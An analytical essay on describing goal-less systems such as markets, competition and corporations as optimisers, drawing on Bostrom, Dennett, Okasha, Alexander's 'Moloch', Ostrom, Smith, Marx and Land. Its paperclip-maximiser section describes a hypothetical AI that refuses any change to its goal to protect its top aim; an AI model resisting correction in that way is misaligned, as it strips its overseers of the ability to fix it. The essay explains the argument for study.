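# Moloch, the market and the corporation as slow AI: describing systems without a goal-holder as optimisers

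## Optimisation with and without someone who has the goal

Writers on politics, economics and technology often describe a social system as if it were a single agent with aims. Journalists write that the market wants lower interest rates. The essayist Scott Alexander named the kind of competition that leaves every competitor worse off "Moloch", after a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. The novelist Charles Stross calls the corporation a "slow AI", an artificial goal-seeker made up of people. Adam Smith, Karl Marx and the philosopher Nick Land all described markets in language that properly belongs to agents. People now talk the same way about AI collectives, which are groups of AI systems that interact with none in charge.

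Describing a system as if it had goals can be useful. Someone who thinks of a firm as wanting money will correctly predict much of what it does. But wants normally belong to someone who can also make plans, keep secrets, bear grudges and have second thoughts. Readers who accept that a firm wants money tend to assume, often without noticing, that it can do these other things too, which may be false.

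### Four terms and a supermarket

On a busy afternoon in a supermarket, each shopper hopes to leave soon and joins the shortest checkout queue. This keeps the queues at roughly the same length. When a till closes, the people waiting there spread out over the others, and a few minutes later the queues are level again.

The checkout area is an *optimiser*, a process that reliably pushes the world towards states that score higher on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Here the measure is how even the queues are. Each shopper is a *goal-holder*, meaning a person, body or program that represents an aim and chooses actions because they serve it. But the shoppers aim to get home, and nobody is trying to keep the queues even. Evenness is therefore an *as-if goal*, a quantity that a system's behaviour tends to raise although no part of the system aims at it. A manager who says the queues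 "like to balance themselves" is using *personification*, which means describing a system in terms of wants, beliefs and plans.

The manager's remark predicts well up to a point. Suppose one cashier works twice as fast as the rest. Shoppers who notice will accept a longer queue at that till, so the queues will settle at unequal lengths. A system that really had the goal of level queues would correct the difference, but the shoppers won't, because they were never trying to level the queues. An as-if goal describes a system correctly only while whatever actually drives the system happens to produce that outcome.

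"Optimiser" is the loosest of these terms. According to *Defining optimization*, a research page from agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), the field has no accepted formal definition, and people mostly feel that they "know it when they see it". A broad definition counts even a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it reliably keeps water in the bottle. The loose sense works for sorting everyday cases, but a formal test of collective agency needs a stricter one.

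### The paperclip maximiser

The most famous optimiser in writing about AI risk is an imaginary machine that holds a goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not share human motives. A machine far more intelligent than any person might have the sole aim of serving humanity, or it might have an aim that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist every attempt to change it. Bostrom also imagined well-meaning programmers making a bad mistake in designing the goal system, after which the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

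The destruction results from a goal with no upper limit. The machine can always make one more paperclip, and even without ill will towards anyone, it could use all the metal, energy and land that people depend on to do so.

The paperclip machine's resistance to correction needs a separate argument. A machine will judge a proposed new goal by how well adopting it would serve its current top goal. The paperclip machine would make fewer paperclips if it had a different goal, so it refuses the change. Bostrom used this reasoning to reassure as well as to warn, since a machine that starts out friendly has the same reason to stay friendly. The argument applies only to minds with a definite top goal, and Bostrom doubted that human beings have one.

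LessWrong is a discussion site where much of this thinking took shape. Its reference wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* says the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional charge, whereas a story about an AI told to cure cancer would set readers arguing about cancer. Paperclips keep readers' attention on the problem itself, in which competent engineers build a powerful machine without malice and still lose everything. That made the example the standard picture of a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those that people meant it to have.

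There is some dispute about the moral of the paperclip example. Many readers take it as a tale about a bad instruction, in which somebody asked for paperclips and got them. A historical note on LessWrong reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who did much to spread the example, meant a different failure, in which the makers ask for something sensible and the machine ends up with a goal that nobody chose. Bostrom's line about the programmers' mistake fits the common reading better.

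In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander classed evolution, capitalism and politics as "non-human optimizers", which push towards reproductive fitness, money and electability respectively. The human beings who make up Facebook know that people value friendships away from the screen, so in a sense Facebook "knows" it too, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander also warned against taking the comparison too far.

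Bostrom's paper denies that corporations are superintelligences, partly because they are "not sufficiently integrated to count as 'intellects'". The paperclip machine, by contrast, has one mind and one goal, which it defends. A social system may well raise one quantity at the expense of everything else without defending anything, so its resemblance to the machine in raising that quantity is no evidence that it defends a goal.

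### Design without a designer

Natural selection is the clearest example of an optimiser with no goal-holder. It needs variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and differential survival (some variants live to leave more offspring than others).

Suppose that half the cactus seedlings in a valley have spines and half are smooth, that seedlings take after their parents, and that browsing animals eat half of the smooth plants but only a quarter of the spiny ones before they set seed. Out of 200 seedlings, 75 spiny and 50 smooth plants survive, so the spiny share rises to 60%. Each further generation multiplies the ratio of spiny to smooth by 1.5, which brings the share to 69%, then 77%, and about 98% after ten generations. No cactus planned this, though the valley now looks as if someone had fortified it. The animals did have an aim, which was to eat, and the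 outcome makes that harder.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (revised edition, 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the result of natural selection as a leftover pattern with "the appearance of universal purposiveness". He saw the same appearance of purpose in the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's work on machines with a more or less random structure. These machines pass quickly through unstable arrangements and stay longer in stable ones, so an observer who looks after a while finds them in a state that looks deliberate. This is selection in the broad sense, in which a population changes because some variants survive or are copied more than others. Here the population is the machine's successive states, but firms, business practices and computer programs can also undergo selection.

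Biologists routinely talk about the products of natural selection as agents, saying that a cactus "protects itself" or that its spines are a "strategy". The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this habit in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Wilson's review of the book explains its central distinction between type 1 agential thinking, which treats an evolved thing, usually an organism, as an agent, and type 2, which treats selection itself as the agent. The popular version of type 2 is "mother nature", whom Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst.

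Okasha defends type 1 on a condition he calls unity of purpose: the organism's traits must have evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness, which is roughly its success in leaving descendants. Some flowering plants break this condition because they carry genes in their mitochondria, the energy-releasing parts of the cell, that stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through the seed, not the pollen, so these genes are still passed on when pollen fails, and they can spread. Male sterility therefore makes sense as an as-if goal of the genes but not of the plant. Groups fail in a similar way when their members' interests conflict, and Okasha accepts as agents only groups that are almost as unified as an organism.

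Type 2 is harder to defend. It suggests that selection looks over the options and takes the best, but in the valley the only comparison was between plants that happened to be growing there. There is also no general theorem showing that selection maximises fitness. The models in which it does so depend on assumptions that often don't hold, so Okasha concludes that biologists must show adaptation case by case, from evidence.

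The distinction also applies fairly well to society. A company that has survived years of competition corresponds to the cactus, and the competition corresponds to Mother Nature. Evidence that companies behave as if they wanted profit is therefore not evidence that the market wants anything.

Two objections to Okasha matter outside biology. Wilson points out that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting motives and still count as agents, so the condition cannot determine exactly where agent language should stop. The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) complains that Okasha asks how well the concept of an agent describes organisms, when a scientist should ask whether it yields hypotheses that experiments can test. Judging the concept only by its usefulness, as Gardner does, needn't commit a biologist to any claim about minds. According to a summary of Okasha's later paper *Concepts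 of Agency in Biology* (2023), treating an organism as if it were an agent leaves open whether it really is one.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) worked out what it would mean to take predictive success as the test. One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. It is often easier to take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as designed. Hardly anyone who sets an alarm clock knows whether it has a spring or a battery inside, but they can still predict when it will ring. For a chess computer, even the design may be too complicated to follow. Its opponent then takes the *intentional stance* and treats the machine as a rational agent. The opponent works out what the machine ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then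 predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, the opponent might predict that the machine won't take a knight because it can see that it would then lose a rook.

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", because there is nothing more to having them (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). The stance works a little even on a clam or a thermostat. An electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a pump from lightning, saying that lightning "wants" to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

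If lightning can be described as having a goal, can everything? Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. On that basis we would predict that the lectern will stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that the prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit. Much commentary on markets has the same defect, as when people say "the market wanted a correction" after prices have fallen.

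Where the stance adds something, it picks out a real pattern. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would still miss that countless other movements, by other brokers, would have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market. Social systems have many such interchangeable parts, which is one reason agent language suits them.

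Dennett also saw that a system needs more complex internal states to support richer predictions. The box that controls a boiler could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about cold. Suppose the box could also see people shivering, infer from geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. With enough additions like these, its states would make sense only as states about heating a room, and it would be close to being a goal-holder. Most social systems lie somewhere between the simple box and the enriched one, and we can't tell where just by taking the intentional stance.

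Some philosophers distrust the habit of describing systems as optimisers when no one holds the goal. Peter Godfrey-Smith accuses biologists who think this way of "Darwinian paranoia". Dennett considers the phrase propaganda against a useful tool. *Agential thinking* favours caution and argues that the dangers of such thinking have been discussed too little.

### Leviathan, the djinnee and the bank

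People described institutions as creatures long before AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty for its soul, magistrates for its joints, and reward and punishment for its nerves. Hobbes's state at least has a sovereign, so there is someone to ask what it is trying to do. Wiener wrote of bureaus, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood", in which people serve as cogs and levers, and compared the corporation to the djinnee of the fairy tales. He warned that people who hand their decisions to such a machine will get the wrong answers if they ask the wrong questions.

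In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), landowners' agents evicting tenant farmers say they have no choice, because the bank is a monster that breathes profits and dies without them. When one tenant objects that a bank consists only of men, the agents reply that "every man in a bank hates what the bank does", and the bank does it anyway. Later a tenant threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has orders to flatten his house. The driver answers that another man would be on the tractor before the tenant had hanged for it, that the orders come from the bank, that the bank has orders from somewhere in the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot. The driver is surely right that he would be replaced, but it doesn't follow that nobody decided anything. The tenant doesn't believe that either, and argues that men made this thing, unlike an earthquake, and can change it.

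### Putting something in the way

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished a goal-holder from a thing that merely moves in a constant direction by how each responds to an obstacle. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if someone slides a card in between, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo, with a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs the wall. The filings reach the magnet only if nothing blocks their fixed path, whereas Romeo will try any path that might lead to Juliet.

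Wiener made a related point with two devils from theology. The Augustinian devil is disorder, which may be hard to understand but does not change its ways once someone understands it. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who bluffs and changes tactics when found out. Wiener thought physicists face only the Augustinian devil, but he allowed an exception for living things. A germ that medicine seems to have conquered may mutate and return, as though somebody had intended it to.

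Germs are an awkward case for James's test, because they get past the obstacle although none of them has the goal of doing so. A drug kills most of the germs, a few variants happen to survive, and their descendants replace the ones that died. If no such variant exists, the drug works. A planner might prepare for a drug that nobody has used yet, or hide its resistance until the doctors stopped looking, but germs do neither. Recovery from interference is therefore not enough to show that a system contains a plan. How the system recovers is better evidence, especially whether it acts before the obstacle arrives.

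When somebody says that a market, a company or a crowd of AI systems wants something, we can ask what quantity rises, who, if anyone, aims at it, and what the system would do if somebody obstructed it. It could stop like the filings, come back in altered form like the germ, or look for another way in like Romeo.

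## Moloch: competition described as a god

In Part II of "Howl" (1956), the poet Allen Ginsberg asks what sphinx of cement and aluminium broke open people's skulls and ate their imagination. His answer is Moloch, whose blood is running money and whose fingers are ten armies. Readers often take Ginsberg's Moloch for capitalism. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander agreed that capitalism was a big part of it but thought it didn't quite fit. He used the name for whatever keeps a society doing things that nearly everyone in it hates.

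Alexander retells a joke from the scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere hurt one another although nobody wants it, and she answers, "Oh. Well, then stop." The essay is about why they can't. Alexander doesn't think Moloch is a real demon, and says that talking about the system as if it had a will shows how far it is from having one. An arms race, for example, consists of governments reacting to one another, with no will behind it.

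Alexander personifies competition to make readers notice that nobody is behind it, which is an unusual use of personification. The electrician who told Dennett what lightning "wants" was predicting what lightning would do. The essay doesn't always keep to Alexander's purpose. By the end, Moloch offers bargains, wants humanity dead and can be killed only by another god, so a reader could easily come away thinking of Moloch as an enemy with plans.

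The name has caught on anyway, and Batu El and James Zou called their 2025 paper on language models competing for audiences *Moloch's Bargain*. The dialogue *Meditations on Mot* reasonably asks why lack of coordination deserves a god if lack of technology doesn't. One answer is that a coordination failure consists entirely of things people do, so we are tempted to suppose that somebody is behind it, whereas nobody looks for a culprit when a disease has no cure yet.

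### Fourteen examples of two kinds

Alexander begins with an invented country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, criticises it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them because the others would enforce them.

Fourteen less contrived examples follow. The first ten involve intense competition and range from the prisoner's dilemma (in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does) to sweatshops, arms races and cancer. In one, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, the rats that give up art for foraging survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art. In another, parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses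 near good schools, and end up with the same houses and less time at home.

*Multipolar traps* are situations in which each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, so they all end up worse off. In the purest cases, a competitor who refuses to give it up does not survive.

The last four examples are education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress. In each, something outside the competition, usually social stigma, stops a race to the bottom. The system keeps working tolerably, but nobody inside can improve it. For example, a scientist who is alone in adopting stricter statistical methods will publish fewer exciting results than colleagues who don't.

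Scientists might only need to agree on a date to switch to better methods, because Alexander thinks they would happily follow if everyone else did. In the country of electric shocks, too, nobody would have a reason to start again if everybody stopped at once. An agreement alone might not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each player has a reason to break it as soon as both have made it.

### A thousand fish farms

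Alexander had already worked out the clearest of the fourteen cases in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique of free-market politics that he reposted in 2017 with a note that it no longer fully reflected his views. A thousand identical fish farms, owned by a thousand companies, share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700.

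Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so total profit falls by $700. The same is true for each farm that later switches its filter off. If *k* farms have no filter, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k*, and total profit is 700 × (1,000 − *k*).

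| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than they did when the lake was clean. Each remaining filter owner can still gain $299 by joining them. Until 700 farms have done so, filters disappear only because their owners choose to switch them off. After that, selection also removes filters, because a farm that keeps one loses money every month and eventually goes bankrupt.

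Steve proposes a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the others earn $699, and the others soon turn their filters off again. In the FAQ, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Alexander chose fish farms because waste drifts across property lines, so the usual free-market remedy of dividing the lake into private plots would fail.

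Although Alexander lists this case under competition, the problem can arise without the farms competing. The calculation doesn't include the price of fish, and no farm takes customers from another. The farms harm each other by polluting the water they share. A thousand households burning cheap coal in one valley could fall into the same trap without competing for anything.

### What Moloch maximises

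A *potential function* is a single quantity that rises whenever any one participant makes a move that benefits that participant. *Potential Games* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) sets out the general theory. On the lake, the function is 299 × *k*, where *k* is the number of missing filters. A farm that drops its filter gains $299 and raises the potential by 299, and putting the filter back reverses both changes. If farms make only moves that benefit them, the potential can only rise, and it stops at 299,000 when no filters are left.

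This makes the question of what Moloch maximises precise. The potential is an as-if goal, because the lake's behaviour raises it and nobody on the lake cares about it. Everyone would like total profit to be higher, but it falls by $700 each time the potential rises by 299.

The goal is also easy to reverse. If a filter cost 50 cents a month, switching it off would save the owner 50 cents but cost them $1 in dirty water, so every farm would install one unasked, and the same self-interest that pollutes the lake would clean it. A monthly fine of $300 would have a similar effect, since dropping a filter would leave the owner $1 worse off. A god who wanted dirty water would look for a way round the fine, which the process on the lake cannot do. Individual farmers might well bribe the inspector or hide a pipe, but those are the plans of particular people who want to keep their $300.

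Ownership matters as much as price. If four companies each owned 250 of the farms, each would save $300 by switching off one filter and lose $250 across its own farms, so they would switch off all their filters and pollute the lake. If three companies, just as greedy, each owned a third of the farms, each would lose about $333 for every filter it switched off, so they would keep the filters running and the lake would stay clean.

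Some systems have no potential function, meaning no single quantity that rises with every self-interested move. Suppose a famous brand wants its packaging to look different from a cheap copy's, while the copy's maker wants the two to look the same. Both packets start out red. The brand changes to blue, the copy follows, the brand goes back to red, and the copy follows. Each move benefited the company that made it, yet both packets are red again, so no quantity can have risen at every step. It is therefore a mistake to ask what Moloch maximises in this market, even though both companies have clear aims.

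### Four brakes and a Gardener

Alexander acknowledges that competition hasn't yet destroyed everything people value, and offers four explanations. One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply, and Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty. Another is physical limits. Starved slaves do less work, so beyond some point more cruelty reduces the owner's profit.

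The third brake is that many competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. The fourth is coordination, the only one Alexander trusts as a long-term solution. It requires agreement and enforcement, which he finds in governments but also in guilds, religions, friendships and students' disapproval of cheats.

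Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. A plantation with robots to pick its coffee doesn't have to attract workers, and one that uses a toxic pesticide without its customers knowing doesn't have to please them. Drugs and tracking devices could remove some of the physical limits on exploitation. Minds that could copy themselves would use up spare resources almost immediately, whereas humans need nine months to have a baby. Coordination works only while the people coordinating have most of the force, and he thinks a superintelligent machine would by definition have more. Without a great effort to prevent it, he expects the future to belong either to a single machine with an arbitrary goal, like the paperclip maximiser, or to copied minds that compete until they have discarded everything worth having, possibly including consciousness.

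Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener", a ruler who can see the whole system and has no rivals. He considers monarchy because a king has already won every competition, but kings still have foreign rivals and must keep their generals loyal. A well-run country would also face pressure from countries that had sacrificed more to compete. He therefore wants a Gardener over the entire universe, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is far enough ahead to suppress all competition.

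This would replace competition, which optimises without a goal-holder, with a machine that holds a goal and has no competitors. The machine would be as powerful as the paperclip maximiser, so the outcome would depend on giving it the right goal. The companies that might build it are also competing with one another, so building it could be a multipolar trap too.

### Ricón's objection: people are not that selfish or that isolated

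The blogger José Luis Ricón went through Alexander's fourteen examples one by one. He thinks most of them require people to be completely selfish and never talk to each other. In the country of electric shocks, he argues, somebody would say over dinner that the system is absurd. Families don't usually kill their own members, so the rule would lapse at home, then among friends, and finally everywhere. That is plausible where people have someone they can safely talk to, but police states recruit informers partly to take that safety away.

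Ricón also argues that most real dilemmas are repeated, and that people who meet again have reasons to cooperate. In the fish farm example, repetition does make a clean lake possible, but it doesn't give the farmers a way to bring one about. Suppose every farmer vows to run a filter until anyone cheats, and never again after that. A cheat gets $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, while an honest farmer gets $700 every month. Cheating doesn't pay unless the farmer values next month's dollar at less than about 30 cents today, and few people are so impatient. But the farmers would have to detect one missing filter among a thousand, and a single broken filter would cost them a total of $700,000 a month for ever.

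He suggests that the picture would be much less gloomy if we assumed people were 95% selfish rather than 100%. But in the lake example, a farmer who counts each dollar a neighbour loses as five cents of his own still gains about $249 by turning off his filter. He would have to count it as 30 cents before he kept the filter on for his neighbours' sake.

Ricón's solution for the lake is a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed it, after which a court enforces it. Mike could earn $999 by refusing to join Steve's pact, but he would earn nothing by refusing this contract, because his refusal would cancel it for everyone. A stubborn farmer might still demand payment for signing. Ricón accepts that courts would then have to decide who originally had the right to pollute.

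Alexander had answered a similar proposal in the FAQ, using the example of a man who farms wasps in a residential street. In his view, neighbours who founded a town where every resident signs an agreement against wasps, pays dues and accepts punishment for breaking the rules would have reinvented government. Ricón replies that *governance*, meaning rules and enforcement for a particular purpose, is much narrower than a government with authority over everything. Both men would have a third party punish cheats on the lake, but they disagree about how much power that party needs.

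Their disagreement about markets is more substantial. Alexander writes that in a sufficiently ruthless industry Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". Ricón answers that real companies often have room to choose, and that some choose to stop fighting. The staff of PayPal and its rival X.com had been working themselves to exhaustion to beat each other, but in 2000 the two companies agreed to merge on equal terms. The calculation with three and four owners shows why a merger can end a trap. Ricón also cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution, though he admits there is some evidence of one in employment protection.

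Ricón's best point is that the name Moloch covers several different problems. People lose money in dollar auctions, where the runner-up also has to pay, because they don't see where the rules lead. Casinos exploit quirks of the brain. Cancer cells don't respond to incentives; they multiply because of copying errors, and selection favours those that multiply fastest. A warning beforehand would help the bidders and a fine would help the fish farmers, but neither would affect a tumour. Ricón adds that evolution could do nothing about an approaching meteorite, while people in a market can see a shortage coming and prepare, so comparing markets to evolution leaves out the foresight of the people in them.

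### Mowshowitz: Moloch hasn't won

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), objects more simply that the world doesn't look the way the essay suggests it should. Dollar auctions are not common online, and coffee is not routinely poisoned. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, many families spend a reasonable amount on housing, and scientists are cooperating to improve their statistics. Mowshowitz accepts only Alexander's example of Congress, and says he can imagine worse even there.

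A list of things that have gone well doesn't explain why they did. Food inspectors, who keep some of the poison out of the coffee, are an example of Alexander's fourth brake. But Mowshowitz also offers an explanation in the sequel, *Perfect Competition*. He agrees that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one competitors are fighting over, and concludes that competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains. The textbook definition requires identical products, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs, and almost no market comes close to meeting it.

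*Imperfect Competition* (Zvi, 2019) describes three shops within a few blocks of each other in New York that sell the same packet of butter for $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49. Shoppers don't compare every price, and they don't want to walk far or visit several shops. At farmers' markets, customers become loyal to particular growers, and a grower who loves plum tomatoes can keep growing them when another crop would pay better. Each of these imperfections lets somebody act on a value other than profit.

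In the comments, Brendan Long objected that the "value" Mowshowitz wants to protect is mostly monopoly profit. When competition forces farmers to sell food at cost, the food still exists and customers pay less for it. Mowshowitz replied that inefficient markets allow some kinds of value that efficient ones would wipe out. Long seems right about the butter, because shoppers gain what the most expensive shop loses by cutting its price. But when Steve switches off his filter, the fish farms together lose $700 and no customer gets cheaper fish, so a reader can accept Long's defence of competition and still worry about the lake.

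Mowshowitz also doubts that a system can stay at the bottom. People with nothing to spare stop maintaining roads, defending norms and raising children, and eventually a shock makes the system collapse. He thinks despair is also harmful, because people who expect ruthless competition start behaving ruthlessly before they have to.

Mowshowitz believes that where Moloch wins locally, the usual cause is that people sacrifice what they value in order to be seen sacrificing it, and reward others who do the same. He calls these people "Moloch's Army" and acknowledges that he hasn't yet justified the claim. If he is right, part of what looks like an as-if goal is something that particular people actually pursue. The example of the fish farms on the lake doesn't require such people, so it isn't evidence for them.

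Both critics make an exception for very powerful AI. Ricón says Alexander's two futures may be real dangers, and Mowshowitz concedes that saying "not today" won't work against a very strong optimiser. Writing in 2015, Ricón could treat that as a distant problem and call the Moloch of the present overrated, but the exception has since become much harder to set aside.

### Ostrom's fishers and farmers

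When readers of the FAQ suggested that the fish farmers would keep a voluntary pact, Alexander answered, "Empirically, no." He pointed out that fleets had fished the cod off Newfoundland until the stock collapsed, and argued that strict government quotas would have saved it. Others proposed elaborate schemes of private ownership, and he replied that the fishermen had never adopted any. The cod are an awkward example because Canada had been setting quotas since the 1970s. It set them too high, partly because its scientists overestimated how many fish there were.

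The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered a much broader set of cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied groups of 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation systems and could easily ruin them. A lake with a thousand farms falls within that range. Some groups failed, but others had kept a shared resource going for centuries without privatising it or handing it to the state.

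In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a rota. Each September they list the usable sites and draw lots for them, and then they move one site along each day so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. The rota needs little policing, because a fisher who takes someone else's site will meet its rightful user there that morning. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The official who enforces it may keep half of each fine.

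Ostrom even found an agreement similar to Ricón's contract. Near Los Angeles, cities and companies were pumping so much groundwater that seawater had begun to seep in. In one basin they negotiated an agreement to pump less, which would take effect only once the holders of 80% of the water rights had signed. They also relied on a court, as Ricón's fish farmers would.

Fines in the successful cases were often surprisingly small. Only large fines would deter purely selfish farmers. If an inspector caught a missing filter only one month in ten, the fine would have to be over $2,990 to outweigh a monthly gain of $299. Ostrom's explanation was that many people will keep a rule as long as they see most others keeping it. A small fine shows the cheat that somebody noticed and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones paying for a filter.

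This is strong evidence against "Empirically, no" as a general answer. It counts less against the later essay, where Alexander treats traditions and guilds as coordination and insists on enforcement as well as agreement. Ostrom's fishers enforce their rules too. Those at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia claim an eleven-mile stretch of water and defend it against outsiders. But Alexander repeatedly contrasts what someone could see from a "god's-eye view" with what people can do from inside the system. The fishers of Alanya were inside it, but they could see the whole problem and changed the rules themselves.

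They also had advantages that many groups lack. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users could change, easy ways to monitor one another, and a government that let the users manage the resource themselves. At Bodrum, farther west along the same coast, trawlers and charter boats crowded in beside the small fishing boats, and the groups never managed to agree on rules.

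## The market as an agent that wants something

The fishers of Alanya could meet and agree on a rota. Most of the people who grow, ship and roast the coffee for a café in Oslo will never meet, and nobody plans all their work, yet the café has coffee every morning. Writers have often credited the workings of markets to something other than the people in them. Adam Smith wrote of an invisible hand, Karl Marx of capital that moves by itself, and Nick Land of an intelligence, though they meant very different things.

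### An invisible hand and an automatic subject

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith argued against restricting imports. He pointed out that a merchant prefers to invest at home, where he can more easily watch over his money, and chooses the business whose produce will be worth most. When every merchant does this, the nation's income rises. Smith wrote that an invisible hand leads the merchant "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

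The nation's income is an as-if goal here, and the merchants' caution and wish for profit explain why it rises without any need for an invisible hand. Smith had used the phrase before, in an essay on the history of astronomy, where he remarked that ancient people saw gods behind thunder and storms but saw no "invisible hand of Jupiter" when fire burned or heavy things fell. The historian Emma Rothschild takes the merchant's invisible hand as a mild joke, which seems likely, since Smith had already explained why people imagine such hands. He also claimed only that merchants who pursue their own interest "frequently" serve society.

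Marx took personification more seriously in *Capital Volume One*. He compared a farmer who sells corn for £3 to buy clothes with a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. The farmer is finished once he has the clothes. The merchant starts and ends with money, so his only purpose is the extra £10, and the £110 can start another round just as the £100 did. The process has no natural stopping point. Marx describes value as passing from money into goods and back again, growing as it goes. The German text calls value an "automatic subject", which an older English translation softens to "an automatically active character".

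Marx mocks the idea that money has an "occult quality" of adding to itself, and later chapters trace the extra £10 to workers whose labour adds more value than their wages cost. But he does think that the process takes over the people who run it. The owner who pursues wealth without limit becomes "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". So the owner of each fortune holds the goal of making it grow. Competition makes that goal hard to give up, because an owner who stops reinvesting loses customers to rivals who keep reinvesting, much as the last fish farms with filters would go bankrupt.

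Some business owners retire, though, and some family bakeries stay the same size for decades. Marx's claim allows for this, because he says that people function as capitalists "only in so far as" they pursue ever more wealth. These owners are therefore not counterexamples, but for the same reason we can't use the claim to work out how many business owners behave this way.

### Land's runaway circuit

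Land explains capitalism without relying on capitalists. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting any drift to keep a room at one temperature. Capitalism, in Land's account, runs on positive feedback, in which commerce and industry drive each other faster and faster. A company sells more, buys better machines with the profits, and then has more to sell. Land's essay *Teleoplexy* adds that people must first divert resources from immediate consumption into better equipment, and an economist could accept this whole account.

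Land then writes that the circuit "grows in order to grow", and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". According to the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI", and in 1993 described capitalism's history as "an invasion from the future". D'Ancona takes this to mean that later events cause earlier ones, and Land may well intend it literally. He told Monica Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that some other beings in his circle's writings, said to haunt the living, were not metaphors and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea.

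Growth can cause more growth without having a purpose, so it is misleading to say that capitalism grows "in order to" keep growing. If someone holds a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, the speaker howls because the microphone picks up the sound and the amplifier makes it louder, over and over. The howl has no purpose, and it stops when someone moves the microphone. Capitalist growth can stop too. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and officials, bankers and voters with their own plans tried to revive it.

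Land also writes that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If so, no event could show that something other than capital was driving it. The claim has the same defect as explaining Dennett's lectern by beliefs and desires that someone chose to fit what it was already doing. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's philosophy, credits him with following real tendencies of capitalism but doubts that capital has become independent of human subjects. Land has good reason to say that nobody is in charge of economic growth, but it doesn't follow that growth directs itself.

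### Monsters that run on people

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare the market to a monster without a mind. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror novel *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebel against their makers. A popular internet joke presents large language models as shoggoths, vast and alien behind a friendly face. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) replied that language models have much older cousins in markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi's blog post *On Shoggothim* (2023) adds corporations and states to the list. Shalizi points out that language models process what people have written, whereas these older systems "actually run on human beings".

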